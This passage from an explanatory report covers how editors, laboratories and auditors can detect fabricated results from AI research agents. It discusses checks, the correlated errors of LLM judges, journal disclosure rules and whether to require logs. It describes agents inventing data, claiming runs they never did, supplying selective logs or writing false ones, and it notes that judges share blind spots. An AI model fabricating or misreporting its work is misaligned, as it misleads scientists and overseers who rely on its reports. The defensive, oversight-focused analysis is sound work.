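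The cost of such repeats may not fall as quickly as the cost of producing claims. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical testing to remain expensive unless there is major investment in laboratories. They suggest that contract research companies, which already run experiments for others, could offer testing to AI agents. They also recommend using simulations to filter out weak ideas, but not as a substitute for experiments. Even with enough money, repeating a crop trial means waiting for another growing season, and repeating a clinical trial requires new patients and may take years.

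## Combining the checks and acting on a flag

Repeating an experiment can take months or years, so most people who judge an agent's results need faster checks to decide which results are worth repeating. No single check covers all five kinds of false result.

| Check | Access needed | What it can catch | Main blind spot | Usual false alarm | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic tests | Paper, and raw data for most tests | Values typed in by hand, copied rows, missing correlations | Data from a well-written script; real numbers under the wrong label | Typing errors, rounding, mislabelled tables | Minutes for a paper, up to days for a large dataset |
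| Number tracing | Result files and logs | Misattributed numbers, numbers with no source | Invented values that a script saved to a file | A real value that the agent never saved or labelled vaguely | Low once automated |
| Code and transcript audit | Code, logs, transcript | Hard-coded calculations, substituted data, skipped work, hidden runs | Anything done outside the log | Test data that the agent later replaced | Hours to days of skilled work |
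| Activation probes | The model itself | Possibly, claims that the model represents as false | Honest mistakes; nobody has tested probes on fabricated research | Made-up data in software tests | Little computing, but many labelled examples |
| Reruns | Code and computers, or a laboratory | Any result that is wrong by a noticeable amount | Invented values close to the truth | Chance variation, different hardware | From minutes of computing to years for a clinical trial |

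Combining checks helps when they miss different problems. Searching the code can find random values that forensic tests and tracing would both miss. Tracing is the check most likely to find a genuine score copied from the wrong run.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are false, and a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The check flags 80 of the false results and 90 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 170 flagged results, or 47%, are false.

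Someone then runs a second check of the same quality on those 170, with errors independent of the first check's. It flags 64 of the 80 false results and 9 of the 90 honest ones, so 88% of the results with two flags are false. However, requiring two flags misses 36 of the 100 false results, up from 20 with the first check alone. Since 90 of the 170 results flagged by the first check were honest, a single flag is a good reason to look more closely at a result but a poor reason to accuse anyone.

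The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any check, the odds that a result is false are 1 to 9. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 8 here, so one flag raises them to 8 to 9 and a second raises them to 64 to 9. Some findings raise the odds by much more than a factor of 8, such as a script that still produces its results after the auditor has renamed its data file.

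A pass is much weaker evidence when the check has low sensitivity. Carlisle's comparison of patient groups caught about 16% of the trials with false data at *Anaesthesia*. Even if a test with that sensitivity never flagged a genuine result, a pass would lower the chance that a result is false only from 10% to about 8.5%.

### Why two flags may count as one

The figure of 88% depends on the checks making their errors independently, and two LLM judges don't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is:

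n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one reason judges make the same mistakes, which is that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, especially when the answer comes from a model by the same provider. A judge that would have taken the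 same shortcut as an agent may therefore fail to flag it.

None of these experiments involved fabricated research, so the correlations are only a guide. The last column of the table is for two checks with the error rates above and a correlation of 0.56. Both checks would flag 73% of the false results, but they would also both flag 6% of the honest ones, instead of the 1% expected if they were independent.

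| Share of results that are false | False after one flag | After two independent flags | After two correlated flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 57% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 92% |

Two statistical tests of one dataset are not independent. One mislabelled column of standard errors can make a paper fail both SPRITE and Carlisle's method, and data from a random-number script will usually pass several tests.

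Checks that work in different ways provide more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but their mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. It is better to combine an LLM judge with a check that uses no language model, such as a fixed-rule search of the files or a rerun.

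### A journal with the paper and its data

An editor can run GRIM, statcheck and a search for duplicate rows in minutes. If the raw data are available, the next step is to compare their correlations with those in real data from similar studies. For a paper by an AI agent, it makes sense to ask for the code, result files and log behind the main result even if nothing looks wrong, because the tests an editor can run alone are weak at detecting data fabricated by a script.

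Some editors already ask for such material when they are suspicious. Wu Di of the Chinese journal *Bulletin of Science and Technology* requests the raw data, images, analysis code and a statement on AI use, according to China Youth Daily's *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”* (2026). Wu treats AI-text detector scores only as a reference. This is sensible because a detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, which has little bearing on whether anyone ran the experiment.

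The editor can stop investigating if the files explain the flag, for instance by showing that a participant skipped a question. If the authors can't supply the records, the journal can decline the paper without deciding whether the data were fabricated. A rerun by someone other than the authors is worth requesting when doctors might act on the main result or many researchers would build on it.

### A laboratory that runs the agent

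The laboratory has the files and can usually repeat a computation easily, so it has little reason to start with forensic tests. It can first trace the paper's numbers to logged runs, then rename the data file, count the runs, and read what the agent did after each failure. If the model is open-weight, a probe might suggest which other steps to read, but a clean probe score doesn't justify skipping any of these checks. The last step is to rerun the main result and a random sample of the others on a machine the agent can't reach.

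When a number has no source, the laboratory can recompute and replace it, or remove it from the paper, without settling whether the agent made it up. The work is done when the main numbers trace to runs, the code does what the paper describes, and the reruns agree within normal variation.

### An outside auditor with some of the records

An auditor should first ask who chose the records and whether the agent could have changed them. If the agent supplies logs for only ten of 30 runs, those may be the ten with the best results. The auditor should therefore choose which claims to check, starting with the main one, and ask for the script, run and seed behind each.

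If the code and data are available but the logs aren't, rerunning the code can partly replace the logs, though it won't show how many other runs there were. If the logs exist but nobody will release them, the auditor can ask to inspect them on the laboratory's own computers. Once the remaining claims can't be checked without records that nobody will provide, the auditor should stop and report those claims as undecided, separately from any that the evidence contradicts.

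### After a flag

While somebody looks into a flagged result, nobody should submit it, issue a press release about it or run further experiments that rely on it. Whoever runs the agent should copy the working directory and logs at once, before the agent or an automatic clean-up changes them. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) tells editors to refer breaches of integrity to their contact at the publisher.

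The next step is to check other results from the same agent, because hundreds of copies of it may use the same script. If the script's function for loading data returns random numbers when a file is missing, every project that used the function is suspect, and a text search can find them all. Outsiders have a harder time finding the affected papers. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like those researchers have, which would link it to the papers it helped produce. They point out that agents change with every update, so it isn't obvious when an agent is still the same one. The model version, instructions and surrounding software are probably more useful than an identifier for tracing a fault.

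A rerun then shows whether the flagged result holds up. If it does, and the only fault was a missing file, the authors can add the file. A misattributed number needs correcting, as does every conclusion that depended on it. If nobody ran the main experiment, the paper needs retracting even if a later experiment gives the same answer, because the paper reports work that didn't take place.

The developer should get a report with the model version, the agent's instructions, the transcript and the steps that reproduce the failure. Resnik and colleagues think researchers should also tell other researchers or the public about such faults, as they would with a faulty DNA sequencer, unless confidentiality prevents it. The developer then needs to fix the cause, not just train the model to avoid being flagged.

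### Who answers for the result

Resnik and colleagues argue that an agent can cause a false result but can't be morally responsible for it, because it doesn't understand moral duties and has no motivation of its own to follow them. They compare it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop while the parent has a duty to supervise. On this view, the human authors have a duty to oversee the agent throughout the project, disclose what it did, and account for the research after publication, which includes answering questions, sharing data, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

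Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists should be fully responsible for an agent's fraud. They have some sympathy with the objection that universities don't usually hold senior scientists fully responsible for a student's fraud, but an agent, unlike a student, can't answer for fraud, so if the scientist doesn't, nobody does. They also accept that close supervision takes up some of the time an agent saves, and advise scientists to treat an agent as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism.

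Under the US rule, a finding of misconduct requires at least recklessness. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. They acknowledge, however, that a case against a scientist for an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented, and that investigators need guidance on how to tell recklessness from negligence. What counts as a review matters a good deal, since reading only the output probably wouldn't have exposed the *PRBench* quantum simulation. As more studies report how often agents claim work they never did, it becomes harder for a scientist to say the risk was unknown.

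Nobody seems to have published a direct reply yet, but some earlier work disagrees with parts of the argument. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that an AI can't answer for a paper but argues that science doesn't require this of every author. Levy suggests, as one option, making authors responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. Resnik and colleagues reply that somebody must answer when data turn out to be irreproducible or an image looks fabricated. That is a good reason to have a responsible person for every part of a paper, but it doesn't show that each author must be responsible for all of it.

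*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that the blame shouldn't fall only on the scientist who takes the final step, because developers, laboratories, toolmakers and funders all influence what an agent does. It proposes writing down who is responsible for what. It also warns that a human's final approval gives only an illusion of accountability if that person lacks the time, information or authority to intervene. Sharing responsibility is consistent with the duty to oversee, since a scientist can't properly supervise an agent whose developer provides no usable log. But when many parties are responsible, each could blame the others, so a journal still needs one named person who can produce the evidence for a given result.

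*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) sets a useful standard for that person: taking responsibility for a claim means being able to justify it. An author who doesn't know which run produced a number can't justify it, even if they are willing to accept the blame.

### What journals, conferences and funders require

Nearly all published rules require disclosure, but very few also require records. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covered 32 orthopaedic and general biomedical journals. Of the 29 that had a policy, 28 required authors to disclose AI use and 22 explicitly barred AI from authorship.

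| Who sets the rule | What authors must do |
|---|---|
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) | Name the tool and its purpose; not list AI as an author |
| Springer Nature | Remain accountable; never use AI to fabricate data or results |
| *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) | Include an AI disclosure statement in every published paper |
| NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | Describe important or non-standard use of agents in the method |
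| ICLR, another machine-learning conference | Include a disclosure section; answer for falsehoods a model produces |
| *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* (PJOHNS) | Give the full prompt, date, time, tool and version when AI generates results |

Disclosure policies often leave gaps. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* covers which tool someone used and why, but doesn't mention logs. NeurIPS (2026) exempts basic coding assistance, so authors might not mention an agent that only wrote the analysis script, even though that script could easily contain a fabrication. *Springer Nature journal policies* classes data cleaning as low-risk, although an agent that cleans a dataset can delete or alter real measurements.

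ICLR treats a substantial falsehood produced by a language model as an ethics violation by the paper's authors, and may reject the paper without review. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that the JCI journals promise not to penalize authors for using AI. Both approaches are reasonable, because authors who expect punishment for using an agent are less likely to admit it.

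The PJOHNS rule comes closest to requiring a log, but a prompt and a date don't show what an agent did over the next ten hours. Mo (2026) writes in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that no major journal requires authors to submit the full record of an agent's work. The NIH and the federal misconduct rule hold the researcher responsible, which gives funded scientists a reason to keep logs, but neither specifies what a log of an agent's work should contain. Mo recommends that funders cover this in the data management plans they request.

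Many authors don't follow even the simple rules. Culurgioni (2026) reports in *What's changing in AI & research integrity* that just 5.7% of authors at journals of the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, disclosed any AI use. Some of the others won't have used AI, but confusion probably explains part of the low figure. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Publishers and research-integrity groups are now working on a shared disclosure format, the Vancouver Standard. Until disclosure is more reliable, editors can't assume that a paper without a disclosure statement was produced without an AI agent.

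### Whether to require full logs

The best argument for requiring logs is that they make false results much easier to find, as they did for the automated auditor that Luo and colleagues tested. Mo adds that science has always relied partly on questioning people who have a reputation to lose. An agent has no reputation, and its explanations may not match what it did, so a record of its actions has to replace that questioning.

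Barnett and Spick (2026) show in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that an agent can help produce a plausible paper in 30 minutes. They want journals to ask for evidence that a paper wasn't created instantly, but they expect fraudsters to adapt, for example by registering thousands of analyses in advance. An agent could also quickly write a false log, so a journal that requires logs should ask for ones that a separate program recorded.

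Confidentiality is a serious objection because an agent's transcript may contain patients' details, unpublished ideas or a company's code. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, proposes that authors in such cases keep the full record privately and publish a redacted version or a summary. But a reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a patient's name or a failed experiment, so an independent person who can see the original would have to check.

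A bare record of each action takes about 512 bytes in one system, so a record of 4,000 actions needs only around two megabytes. Saved models, images and raw outputs take up far more, but authors could keep these themselves and send only their hashes. Small research groups may still struggle with the storage and the extra work, so Mo suggests subsidies and a gradual introduction. Mo also worries that scientists will explore less freely if they expect others to examine every unfinished idea.

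Reviewers' time is harder to find. China Youth Daily reports that submissions to IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, rose by 55% over three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. Few reviewers will read thousands of steps for each paper. Mo proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review only for high-stakes claims. If language models do most of the automated checking, their shared errors will limit what they can catch, so the random samples matter even when no check has raised a flag.

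Logs matter less in some fields than in others. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals to require detailed disclosure, but a reader who can verify a proof step by step doesn't need a transcript to know that it holds. Readers can't check an experiment this way, so they depend on its records or on someone repeating it.

A workable rule for experimental work would require authors to keep the complete log, send the journal its hash with the paper, and hand over the relevant parts if a check flags the paper or the journal selects it at random. Reviewers would then read only a few logs, and most confidential material would stay with the authors. The hash would let the journal detect a log that was rewritten after questions arose. It wouldn't reveal experiments that the agent ran on another computer, so the journal would also need a statement, signed by a named author,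 that the log covers every run.
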